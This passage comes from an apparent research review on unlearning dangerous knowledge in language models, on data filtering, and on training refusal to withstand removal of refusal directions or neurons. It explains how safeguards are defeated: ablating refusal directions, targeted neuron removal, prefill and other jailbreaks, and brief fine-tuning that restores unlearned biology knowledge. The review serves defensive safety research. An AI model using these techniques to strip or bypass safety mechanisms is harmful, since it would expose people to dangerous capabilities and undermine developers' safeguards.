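A feature's label can also mislead. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) examines harmless questions that set off a detector built from cybersecurity features, and suggests that some of those features may respond to a style of answer, such as a confident opening followed by a justification, rather than to knowledge of hacking. According to *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), some later methods intervene more selectively to limit such side effects.

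A third approach changes only the weights of the MLP blocks where a model looks up facts about a subject. Finding those blocks is difficult. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) used sports facts and other factual statements to test two automated methods that rank blocks by their effect on the answer. Both methods ranked later blocks above the lookup blocks in Gemma-7B, though one found some of the lookup blocks in Gemma-2-9B. A later block can strongly affect an answer because it helps output a fact that an earlier block retrieved, and editing the later block would leave the stored fact in place.

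Training can also make a correct map of a model's important parts out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that researchers make these maps before an edit, but the edit itself changes which parts matter, so the maps are a poor guide to later updates.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model can score low and still have all of its knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's internal states on chosen subjects without changing any weights. This lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and its MMLU score from 58.9 to 58.1. RMU produces similar scores on the same model, so the score does not show whether a model has lost the knowledge or still has it but cannot express it.

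A model can also score well above chance on the test without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer earns 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. RMU's score of about 30 percent may therefore mean that the model can no longer process the questions normally, rather than that it doesn't know the answers. Similarly, an unlearned model whose score returns to 46 percent may have regained only its test-taking skill.

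Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether the knowledge remained in the model after unlearning. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary training to refuse dangerous questions, all on Zephyr-7B. Before this training, the model scored 64.4 percent on biology and 58.1 on MMLU.

| Method | Biology score afterward | After small changes to internal states | After brief fine-tuning on unrelated text | MMLU before any recovery |
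|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

Neither kind of recovery could have taught the model the answers, because changing its internal states adds no knowledge to the weights, and the fine-tuning text had little or nothing to do with the questions. Guessing answers by their length also can't explain a score as high as 64.7 percent. At least for RMU, almost all of the knowledge must have survived.

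NPO resisted recovery better, and its 45.1 percent is no higher than guessing could achieve. But it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points, so it may have resisted recovery partly because it did more damage.

RMU's suppression of knowledge depends on a small part of the model, much as refusal does. The changes that restored the biology score affected only certain directions in the model's states. In a separate test, Łucki and colleagues deleted a selected 0.9 percent of the weights, and the score rose to 54 percent. So unlearning had added a specialized bottleneck, and the behavior failed when researchers removed it. The suppression was easier to undo than the refusal training that unlearning was supposed to improve on.

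Earlier tests had suggested that RMU does remove knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answers from the internal states of RMU models, and the probes did little better than chance. By contrast, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that probes could recover answers about news articles after NPO and two related methods had suppressed them in the output. RMU keeps the knowledge out of the states that a probe can read but leaves it in the weights, and it returns to those states once something removes the interference.

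### Evaluations from 2026

Newer evaluations mostly confirm that relearning is fast. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn dangerous biology, then trained it on a little of the forgotten material. The model's accuracy, converted from the paper's figures, rose from 26 to 51 percent in one test and reached 63 percent, about its original level, in a stronger one. With an added defense, it reached only 36 percent in the stronger test.

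Such defenses can look better than they are if the attack is weak. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some said to resist relearning. Once the researchers tuned the relearning properly, none of the methods prevented it.

RMU looks more robust in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026), but the attacks in that paper were limited to prompts. The best one raised the biology score of Zephyr-7B with RMU from 31.7 to 36.4 percent. Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9 percent on the same published model, also by changing only the prompt. An attack can therefore fail because it is weak, even if the model is not robust.

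One of their side results suggests that unlearning can also hide harmless knowledge without removing it. They wrote safe questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones. Zephyr-7B answered 98 percent of the safe biology questions correctly before unlearning with a method called ELM, and 28 percent afterward. When the prompt included other safe questions with their answers, the score rose to 93 percent.

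### Knowledge that dangerous and harmless topics share

A feature that many topics use resembles a hub. Removing it harms all of them, and sparing it leaves part of the dangerous knowledge in place. The RMU objective gives a simple example. Suppose that a dangerous question and a harmless one produce the same state x. Training can't move one without the other, and the total loss is smallest when the new state is

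x′ = (c·u + αx)/(1 + α)

With α = 1, both questions move halfway from their original state to the random pattern, and with α = 9, only a tenth of the way. No value of α suppresses the answer to the dangerous question while preserving the answer to the harmless one.

Real questions overlap only partly, so the damage should be worst for the closest subjects. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a version of this for simple models. Take a linear model that predicts w·x from an input x, where all inputs have length 1. Making it forget an example f by pushing up its error changes the weights by some multiple of f, say s·f. The prediction for any other input then changes by

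s(f·x)

where f·x is the cosine between the two inputs. An input with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten example changes 90 percent as much as the example itself, and one with a cosine of 0.1 changes 10 percent as much.

Language models follow the same pattern. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) generated 352,961 questions at varying distances from the WMDP biology topics and tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Under every method, accuracy fell most near the target and less with distance. For a given method, the losses were nearly identical in three other models, so the researchers attribute the pattern of losses to the method rather than the model.

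Broad tests such as MMLU understate these losses. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only about 1 point, but accuracy on Diamant and colleagues' safe biology questions fell from 98 to 47 percent. In Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 60 to 40 percent and safe biology from 100 to 26 percent, about the level of random guessing. Each subject has only 100 such questions, and no human expert checked the biology ones. Still, the unmodified models answered nearly all of them correctly, so the questions are probably easy, and a drop of half or more is serious.

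The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how unlearning can turn single words from the dangerous texts into triggers that degrade the model's answer to any harmless question containing them.

These studies show that unlearning does more damage to knowledge that is similar to what is being removed, but they don't show that shared structure inside the model causes the damage. Wybitul and Rudner (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this directly. They trained six models that differed in how far training had separated the domain to forget from the domain to keep, then applied three unlearning methods to each. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost less of the ability they were meant to keep, by a factor of about four under two of the methods and only 1.3 under the third. Because the data and the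 unlearning methods were the same throughout, the difference must come from the models.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a threshold beyond which no single training step can make the model forget enough without harming what it should keep. The threshold depends partly on how much forgetting the developer demands, so a modest goal may be achievable when complete removal isn't.

### Why shared directions are a poor place to edit

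*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) comes closest to measuring the hub problem. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on dangerous biology texts and ranked directions by how much the model's states varied along them. The top 50 directions, out of thousands, also accounted for 36.4 percent of the variation on harmless texts. These top directions correspond to general words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", while directions far down the ranking respond to specialized technical content.

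The researchers then checked where different kinds of training change the weights. Within the part of the weight change they analyzed, four standard unlearning methods put 33 to 41 percent into the top 50 directions, and fine-tuning that restores the knowledge put 34 percent there. Unlearning and relearning thus act on largely the same shared directions, which would explain why unlearning causes wide damage and is easy to reverse.

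One of their figures fits this account less well. The top directions vary about four times as much on dangerous text as on harmless text, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 times for the bottom ones, so in relative terms the top directions are more specific to the dangerous subject. Editing them harms performance on harmless text because the model still uses them heavily there in absolute terms.

As a remedy, Sondej and colleagues propose weakening the shared directions in each update before applying it. They multiply the update's component along each leading direction by λ_min/λ, where λ is the strength of that direction and λ_min is the strength of the weakest leading direction. The component along a direction ten times as strong as the weakest shrinks to a tenth of its size, while components along directions outside the leading group don't change.

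The experiments compared this method with five others on three models and five kinds of unwanted content. After relearning, the unwanted answers were still less probable than in the original model, and the drop was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best alternative. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original. However, every method had to stop once it had disturbed ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and under that limit NPO and RMU had hardly reduced dangerous biology knowledge even before relearning. Part of the advantage therefore comes from a larger initial reduction rather than greater resistance to relearning. The relearning also used only a few hundred texts, so a more determined attacker might recover more.

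The shared directions are the worst target here, because changing them harms everything else and fine-tuning soon changes them back. This contradicts a simple reading of hub theory, in which hubs are the most effective target. An edit lasts longer when it changes many narrow directions, each with a weak effect. A single narrow feature is not enough. Farrell and colleagues found that one biology feature affected only some of the questions.

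High-variance directions may not be hubs in the strict sense, since nobody counted their connections. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) comes closer to measuring hubs by building a graph of facts and scoring each fact by its connections to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After one unlearning method, which raises the model's error on the unwanted facts, the relationship reversed in all eight combinations of subject and model, and the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive.

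The proposed reason is that a well-connected fact shares its weights with many other facts, so training repeatedly disturbs those weights. The reversed correlations were only −0.14 to −0.25, which would account for 2 to 6 percent of the variation in survival. After another method, the correlation weakened but stayed positive. *The Curse of Popularity* (2024) makes a related point in its title, that deleting knowledge about popular entities has "catastrophic side effects".

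### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

If hidden knowledge remains in the old weights, one solution is to discard those weights. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used such students to separate what a model does from what it can still do.

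Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, intending to remove the Korean later, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. Its behavior suggested that it had completely unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

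This is stronger evidence than any score on a knowledge test, because the two models differed only in their history and behaved alike, but their behavior diverged as soon as training resumed.

In practice, a developer who wants to remove a skill has no model that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. The students again relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The results were weaker when the teacher had unlearned poorly. On arithmetic, one RMU teacher still got 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems right and only 62 percent of the wanted ones, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

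Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × b × random noise

The value of m sets how much of the old model is removed, from none at m = 0 to all of it at m = 1. The strength of the noise, set by b, mattered less than m. Larger values of m made the unlearning harder to reverse, but the model then needed more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining required.

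English and Korean are unusually easy to separate, and the method worked less well on dangerous biology. In Gemma-2-2B, it made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered MMLU by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training used. That explanation is plausible but untested, and a longer repair might also restore more of the shared knowledge that makes relearning easy.

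### Filtering the training data

The alternative to unlearning is never to teach the model the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their filter checks each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version discards every document with enough of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the main training data. A less strict version passes the flagged documents to a small classifier and keeps the ones it classifies as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

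The filtered models scored at chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, a format that makes guessing harder. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject, over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored nothing in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's states on dangerous text.

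Filtering the training data works better than unlearning because it leaves little knowledge in the weights to recover. When training on unrelated text brings back unlearned knowledge, that knowledge must have been in the weights already. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, which takes much more data.

Filtering can be combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that increased the model's error on medical text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to the training data, but this gave no convincing benefit and often raised the score on the dangerous questions.

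All of these models are small by current standards, so it matters how filtering works in larger ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes one encouraging sign from earlier work by Rathi and Radford. In models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced performance on the filtered subject more as the models grew.

Filtering removes knowledge from a model but not the ability to use that knowledge when it is supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held when a model was both fine-tuned and given the text. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore answer questions that it would fail in a closed test.

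Filtering also requires deciding what counts as dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that this is hard for information with both good and bad uses, but considers filtering safer than current alternatives. It suggests that companies could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. This doesn't help a developer who wants to publish the complete model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities.

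## Training refusal to survive the loss of parts

Removing one direction often stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests, because the model has no substitute for that direction. Several research groups have tried to create one through extra training. They disable the parts that carry refusal, show the model harmful requests, and train it to refuse anyway, so that the remaining parts learn to produce refusal. Afterward, they switch the disabled parts back on. In network terms, they want the ordinary nodes to have enough links to hold the network together without its hubs.

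*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes two earlier methods. Refusal-feature adversarial training (2024) removes a refusal direction and trains the model to keep refusing without it. DeepRefusal (2025) removes the direction at random layers and positions in the text, and also trains the model to recover after its answer has begun to comply.

Training a model to withstand the loss of one refusal direction may leave it vulnerable to the loss of another. Coalson and Hong computed a new refusal direction in a Llama-3-8B model trained with DeepRefusal and removed that direction. The attack success rate was 37.5 percent, compared with 93 percent in the original model.

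### Removing directions one after another

Engineers call a safety device fail-closed if it keeps blocking when part of it breaks, and fail-open if it lets everything through. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in ordinary models is fail-open. In four such models, removing the standard refusal direction raised the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests to between 60 and 92 percent. Earlier work had found several refusal directions in models of this kind, but they evidently don't make refusal robust.

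Jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. All six kinds that the researchers tested weakened the standard direction, by up to 83 percent. In a causal test on a Gemma-2-9B model with an older defense, one jailbreak worked on 82 percent of requests and cut the direction's activation by 96.4 percent. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its answers lowered the success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80 percent.

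Their remedy is to train the model in ten rounds. In each round, they use gradient descent to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction on the list removed from its states, at all layers and positions. The next round starts from the resulting model.

Removing several directions takes some care when they overlap. Suppose the first is r₁ = (1, 0, 0), the second is r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (2, 1, 3). Removing r₁ leaves (0, 1, 3). Removing r₂ from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 3), which contains some of r₁ again. The researchers therefore first replace the list with directions q₁ to qₖ that are at right angles to one another and cover the same space. The edited state is

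x′ = x − q₁(q₁·x) − … − qₖ(qₖ·x)

Here q₁ = (1, 0, 0) and q₂ = (0, 1, 0), so x′ = (0, 0, 3), which has no component along either original direction.

Training minimizes the sum of two penalties. The first applies to a harmful request x with a refusal y as the target answer:

safety loss = −sum over t of log p(yₜ | x, earlier words of y, with q₁ to qₖ removed)

This is large when the edited model gives the next word of the refusal a low probability. A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01. The second penalty applies to harmless requests, with nothing removed:

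utility loss = sum over t of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to every possible next word, and KL measures how far apart they are. It is zero when they are identical. The total is

total loss = safety loss + λ × utility loss

The researchers set λ to 1. When they set it to 0 in Gemma-2-2B, the model complied with only 40.8 percent of harmless requests, so the second penalty helps keep it from learning to refuse harmless requests.

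### What the ten directions show

The main test used Llama-3-8B. Removing all ten directions from the trained model raised the attack success rate only from 0 to 1 percent. Each round of training for a comparison model removed only the newest direction, so the model could still use the earlier ones. Removing all ten directions from that model raised the rate from 0 to 97 percent.

Adding any one of five directions made the comparison model refuse more than 20 percent of harmless requests. But refusal collapsed when the researchers removed the directions together, so a direction that can trigger refusal isn't necessarily a backup for the others.

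The test behind the 1 percent figure is fairly easy, because by the tenth round the model had already practiced refusing without those same ten directions, and only the requests were new. A harder test is to compute a fresh direction in the finished model and remove it. In Llama-3-8B, this gave an attack success rate of 17 percent when the researchers found the direction by gradient descent, which is more than removing all ten old directions did, and zero when they used the difference of averages. In three other models, removing fresh directions gave rates of at most 1.5 percent.

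The main test also doesn't show that the model has ten independent ways to refuse. If refusal survives the loss of all ten directions, something outside the ten must be producing it. To show that each direction is a working backup, the researchers would need to remove nine at a time and check whether the remaining one is enough to produce refusal.

The role of the last five directions is especially unclear, because their average activation was close to zero on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss. Alternatively, the later directions may mostly repeat the earlier ones. The method accepts a new direction even if only a tiny part of it lies outside the others, and the researchers measured activation only for that part. Still, eight of the ten directions were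 measurably more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, so at least three of the last five were.

### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

Coalson and Hong then tested the method on five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, using six kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks succeeded 1.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.1 to 11.1 percent against four other defenses and about 28 percent against the original models.

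The closest competitor was latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. It averaged 2.1 percent. The difference of 0.44 percentage points had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Latent adversarial training did better in two of the five models.

The two defenses differ much more when someone removes a refusal direction. Across four models, the attack success rate averaged 2.5 percent for the new method and 22.4 percent for latent adversarial training. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to whether its refusal has a backup. A model can also gain a backup without training on removed directions. A defense that trains on disturbed input vectors instead averaged 5.5 percent and did slightly better than the new method in Llama-3-8B.

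The trained models complied with 88.5 percent of harmless requests, compared with 70.5 to 77.8 percent under the other defenses and about 95 percent for the original models. This average covers everyday requests, where compliance changed little, and 50 requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer program, where it fell from 92.4 to 79.6 percent. Even 79.6 percent may be too high an estimate, because the training data included 200 requests from the same collection.

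Redundancy also fails to stop some attacks. One attack supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Training lowered its average success rate from 49.6 to 21.7 percent, but the rate remained above 83 percent in Llama-3-8B, the same model that kept refusing after it lost all ten directions. Gemma-2-9B still complied with 21.5 percent of requests under a jailbreak that scrambles word order. In other failures, the model did not recognize the harm behind a fictional story. Extra ways to refuse are little help there, because they all depend on recognizing the harm.

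### Spreading refusal over neurons

Five methods from 2026 apply the same idea to neurons. SafeNeuron, the earliest, finds neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then freezes them while it trains the rest of the model. A frozen neuron doesn't learn but still carries its signal, so the model can keep relying on it. The other four methods set the chosen neurons to zero during training, so the model can't rely on them.

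*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then disables the neurons the classifier relies on most. It repeats the selection as training proceeds. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses classifiers but chooses the neurons only once. It disables them on harmful prompts and, on harmless ones, trains the full model to match the original model's answers.

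In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose Distributed Safety Alignment. They estimate how much worse the model would become at refusing without a given neuron:

score = max(0, −a × g)

Here a is the neuron's activation and g is the rate at which the refusal loss rises as a rises. If a = 2 and g = −0.3, setting the neuron to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal. If g = 0.3 instead, removing the neuron should help refusal, so its score is zero. The researchers disable the highest-scoring neurons throughout training and switch off a random 15 percent of the others at each step, so that refusal does not come to depend on a new small group.

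Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, compare pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. They disable the strongest neurons first, then also disable weaker ones as training continues. They argue that disabling all of them at the start would damage the model and leave too little refusal to build on.

For a fair test, researchers must search for safety neurons again in the finished model, since an attacker would do the same. The table shows what happened when researchers repeated this search, removing more neurons each time.

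| Method | Is the choice refreshed during training? | Result after repeated targeted removal | Example of the cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNeuron | No | 42% attack success after five rounds (83% with no defense) | Mathematics down 2.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B |
| NeuronGuard, Gao and colleagues | Yes | 9% after five rounds (83% with no defense) | Down 1 to 7 points on the task being trained |
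| Mask2Shield, Ying and colleagues | No | 0 to 6% after five rounds on one set of requests, but 12% in one model on another set (average of about 96% on both with no defense) | Mathematics down 7 points in Gemma-7B |
| Distributed Safety Alignment, Xie and colleagues | No, but random neurons change at each step | Refusal survived two rounds | No loss on four tests |
| Addition by Subtraction, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | No, but the set grows | Harm score of 0.11 to 0.33 over five rounds (0.71 to 0.81 with no defense) | Commonsense test down 2 points in Gemma-2-2B |

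The SafeNeuron figures come from Gao and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues. The harm score in the last row runs from 0 to 1 and is based on each request's worst answer across the five rounds, which is stricter than scoring only the final round.

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the models, attacks and judges differ. Results differ even between nominally identical tests. Ying and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used SafeNeuron's removal procedure on an undefended Gemma-7B model with the same 313 harmful requests, but the first group counted 210 harmful answers and the second counted 62.

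The training takes little compute for models of this size. Distributed Safety Alignment took 14.6 minutes on Qwen2.5-7B, and most of the Mask2Shield runs finished within an hour on one GPU. Each step of Coalson and Hong's method needs about twice the computation of an ordinary fine-tuning step, compared with about 11 times for latent adversarial training. None of these methods slows the finished model.

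### Which part of the training does the work

Ying and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of which neurons to disable during training matters. In three models, after training with no neurons disabled, the attack succeeded on 120 to 225 of 313 requests. Disabling random neurons during training reduced this only slightly, to 103 to 217. When training instead disabled the same number of neurons selected by the classifiers, the attack succeeded on only 2 to 7 requests. Training with random neurons disabled evidently gives little protection against targeted removal.

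Matching the original model's answers to harmless prompts was also essential. Without this matching, the attack succeeded at most four times, but 27 to 73 of 100 answers to mathematics questions contained typical refusal phrases.

The other papers' results are less consistent. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that removes safety neurons succeeded on 71 percent of requests after ordinary refusal training. Disabling neurons during training raised the rate to 78 percent. It fell to 4 percent when the researchers added a penalty for differences between the model's output with and without those neurons, a penalty that Ying and colleagues did not need.

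Xie and colleagues found that ordinary training on refusals accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original model gave 279 harmful answers after removal. Plain fine-tuning, or training with only one of their two kinds of disruption, reduced this to between 21 and 38, and the full method reduced it to 9. Differences in training data might explain why plain fine-tuning worked so much better here than in the other two studies, but nobody has tested this.

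The evidence on refreshing the choice of neurons is also mixed. When Gao and colleagues kept the choice fixed, attack success rose from 4 to 29 percent, but the fixed version also chose neurons by SafeNeuron's method, so the comparison changed two things at once. When they varied only how often they refreshed the choice, attack success was 1 percent with the most frequent updates and 26 percent with the least frequent, although frequent updates took about four times as long. Three other methods resist removal with a choice made only once, so refreshing seems to help this method without being necessary in general.

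Gao and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it fits the idea of redundancy poorly. It assumes that an attacker can exploit each safety neuron with probability α, independently of the others, and succeeds by exploiting any one of s neurons. The probability of success is then

1 − (1 − α)^s

With α = 0.1, this is about 65 percent for 10 neurons and 88 percent for 20, so spreading refusal over more neurons would make the model less safe. If the neurons were true backups, the attacker would have to disable all of them. The proof gets a better result for the defended model by treating the neurons disabled in training as unavailable to the attacker, but those neurons are active again in the finished model.

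### Many neurons can still share one direction

Spreading refusal over more neurons does not necessarily spread it over more directions. When Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B, the model gave harmful answers to 299 of 313 requests before their training and 289 after it. The trained model had resisted neuron removal almost completely. Training probably caused more neurons to write the refusal signal, but along a direction that the model still needed in order to refuse.

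The same training worked better in other models. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced harmful answers after direction removal from 133 to 17. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also found that their neuron-based training protected against direction removal, lowering the average harm score in four models from 0.57–0.80 to 0.05–0.30. Training against the loss of neurons can therefore also protect against direction removal, but developers cannot assume that it will.

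On Llama-3-8B, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also compared their method with DeepRefusal, which trains on a single direction. DeepRefusal scored 0.07 after direction removal and 0.25 after repeated neuron removal, while their method scored 0.05 and 0.11. DeepRefusal's larger drawback was that the model refused 48 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original model refused 5 percent, and the model trained with their method refused 1 percent, although its training had included other requests from the same collection.

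### What it costs to remove refusal

An attacker who destroys a model's general ability along with its refusal gains little. One way to measure robustness is therefore by the damage that an attacker has to accept:

cost of removal = smallest loss of general ability among all removals that raise attack success to a chosen level

Suppose three different removals each raise attack success to 85 percent, but lower a test score by 19, 12 and 3 points. An attacker would use the one that lowers the score least, so the relevant loss is 3 points. Researchers can try only some of the possible removals, so the smallest loss they measure is an upper limit on the smallest loss possible.

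Removing refusal from an ordinary model does almost no harm to its other abilities. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 70B with almost no change in its knowledge score. Advocates of spreading refusal hope to make it depend on so many parts that an attacker who removes it will also damage parts that other abilities need.

Coalson and Hong tested this by removing varying numbers of safety neurons from four models, while trying to spare neurons that matter for ordinary requests. Three of the original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85 percent while losing less than 8 percent of their accuracy on general tests. No trained model passed 85 percent before losing about 19 percent of its accuracy. Llama-3-8B was the hardest to break in both versions. The original reached an 88 percent attack success rate after losing 13 percent of its accuracy, and the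 trained version reached only 78 percent after losing nearly 25 percent.

This supports the claim, with two qualifications. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with a typical refusal, so incoherent answers could count as harmful ones and make refusal look easier to remove than it is. But training may also have made the important neurons harder for this ranking to find, in which case an attacker with a better ranking could remove refusal more easily.

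Ying and colleagues removed increasing shares of neurons from a trained Llama-3.2-1B model. They chose the neurons by their safety scores or at random, and tested the model on 313 harmful requests.

| Share of neurons removed | Harmful answers, targeted removal | Harmful answers, random removal | Valid answers, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 313 |
| 2% | 11 | 2 | 313 |
| 5% | 18 | 2 | 213 |
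| 10% | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The model stopped producing usable text before it started to comply with most requests, so Ying and colleagues conclude that aggressive removal destroys language before it restores harmful answers. But they don't report the same series of removals for the original model, which might also break down at 10 percent, so the table cannot show that training made refusal harder to remove without destroying language. The table also gives no count of valid answers after random removal. In the last row, one judge found 16 harmful answers while another found no valid text, so a few harmful answers may be within the judges' margin of error.

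In Distributed Safety Alignment, by contrast, the trained Qwen2.5-7B model gave only 9 harmful answers after targeted removal, and its general ability was nearly intact. Its science score fell from 62.6 to 61.3 percent, its mathematics score rose from 80.7 to 81.8, and it still answered every harmless request in the test. But because the removal failed to stop refusal, these scores don't show how much damage a successful attack would do. The direction experiment is more informative for this model. Removing one direction stopped most refusals, and if that does as little damage as it did in Arditi and colleagues' models, an attacker could disable most refusals with almost no loss of general ability, even if removing enough neurons to do the same would cause heavy damage.

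### Larger models and determined attackers

All the models in these five papers are open-weight and have at most about 14 billion weights, and the developers of each defense tested it themselves. Coalson and Hong left out models that reason before answering, because refusal may work differently in them. Ying and colleagues included one small reasoning model, and the attack still succeeded on 36 of 313 requests after training. Models that handle images can also be harder to protect. When neurons were removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Distributed Safety Alignment reduced the number of harmful answers to unsafe images only from 243 to 231.

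The attackers in these tests adapt to the defense, but only in limited ways. Gao and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the method, and one used nonlinear classifiers to find neurons that the defense might have missed. That attack succeeded on 5 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent against an undefended model. A stronger attacker could combine neuron removal, direction removal and a jailbreak, or search directly for the edit that removes refusal with the least damage to the model.

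Such an attacker could also retrain the model instead of removing parts. Ying and colleagues exclude retraining from the attacks they consider, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning. The other three papers test prompts and removals on finished models. None of the five papers shows whether further training would undo the protection, as it did for several unlearning methods. Redundancy offers no obvious defense against retraining, because fine-tuning can change every part of the model at once, including the backups.
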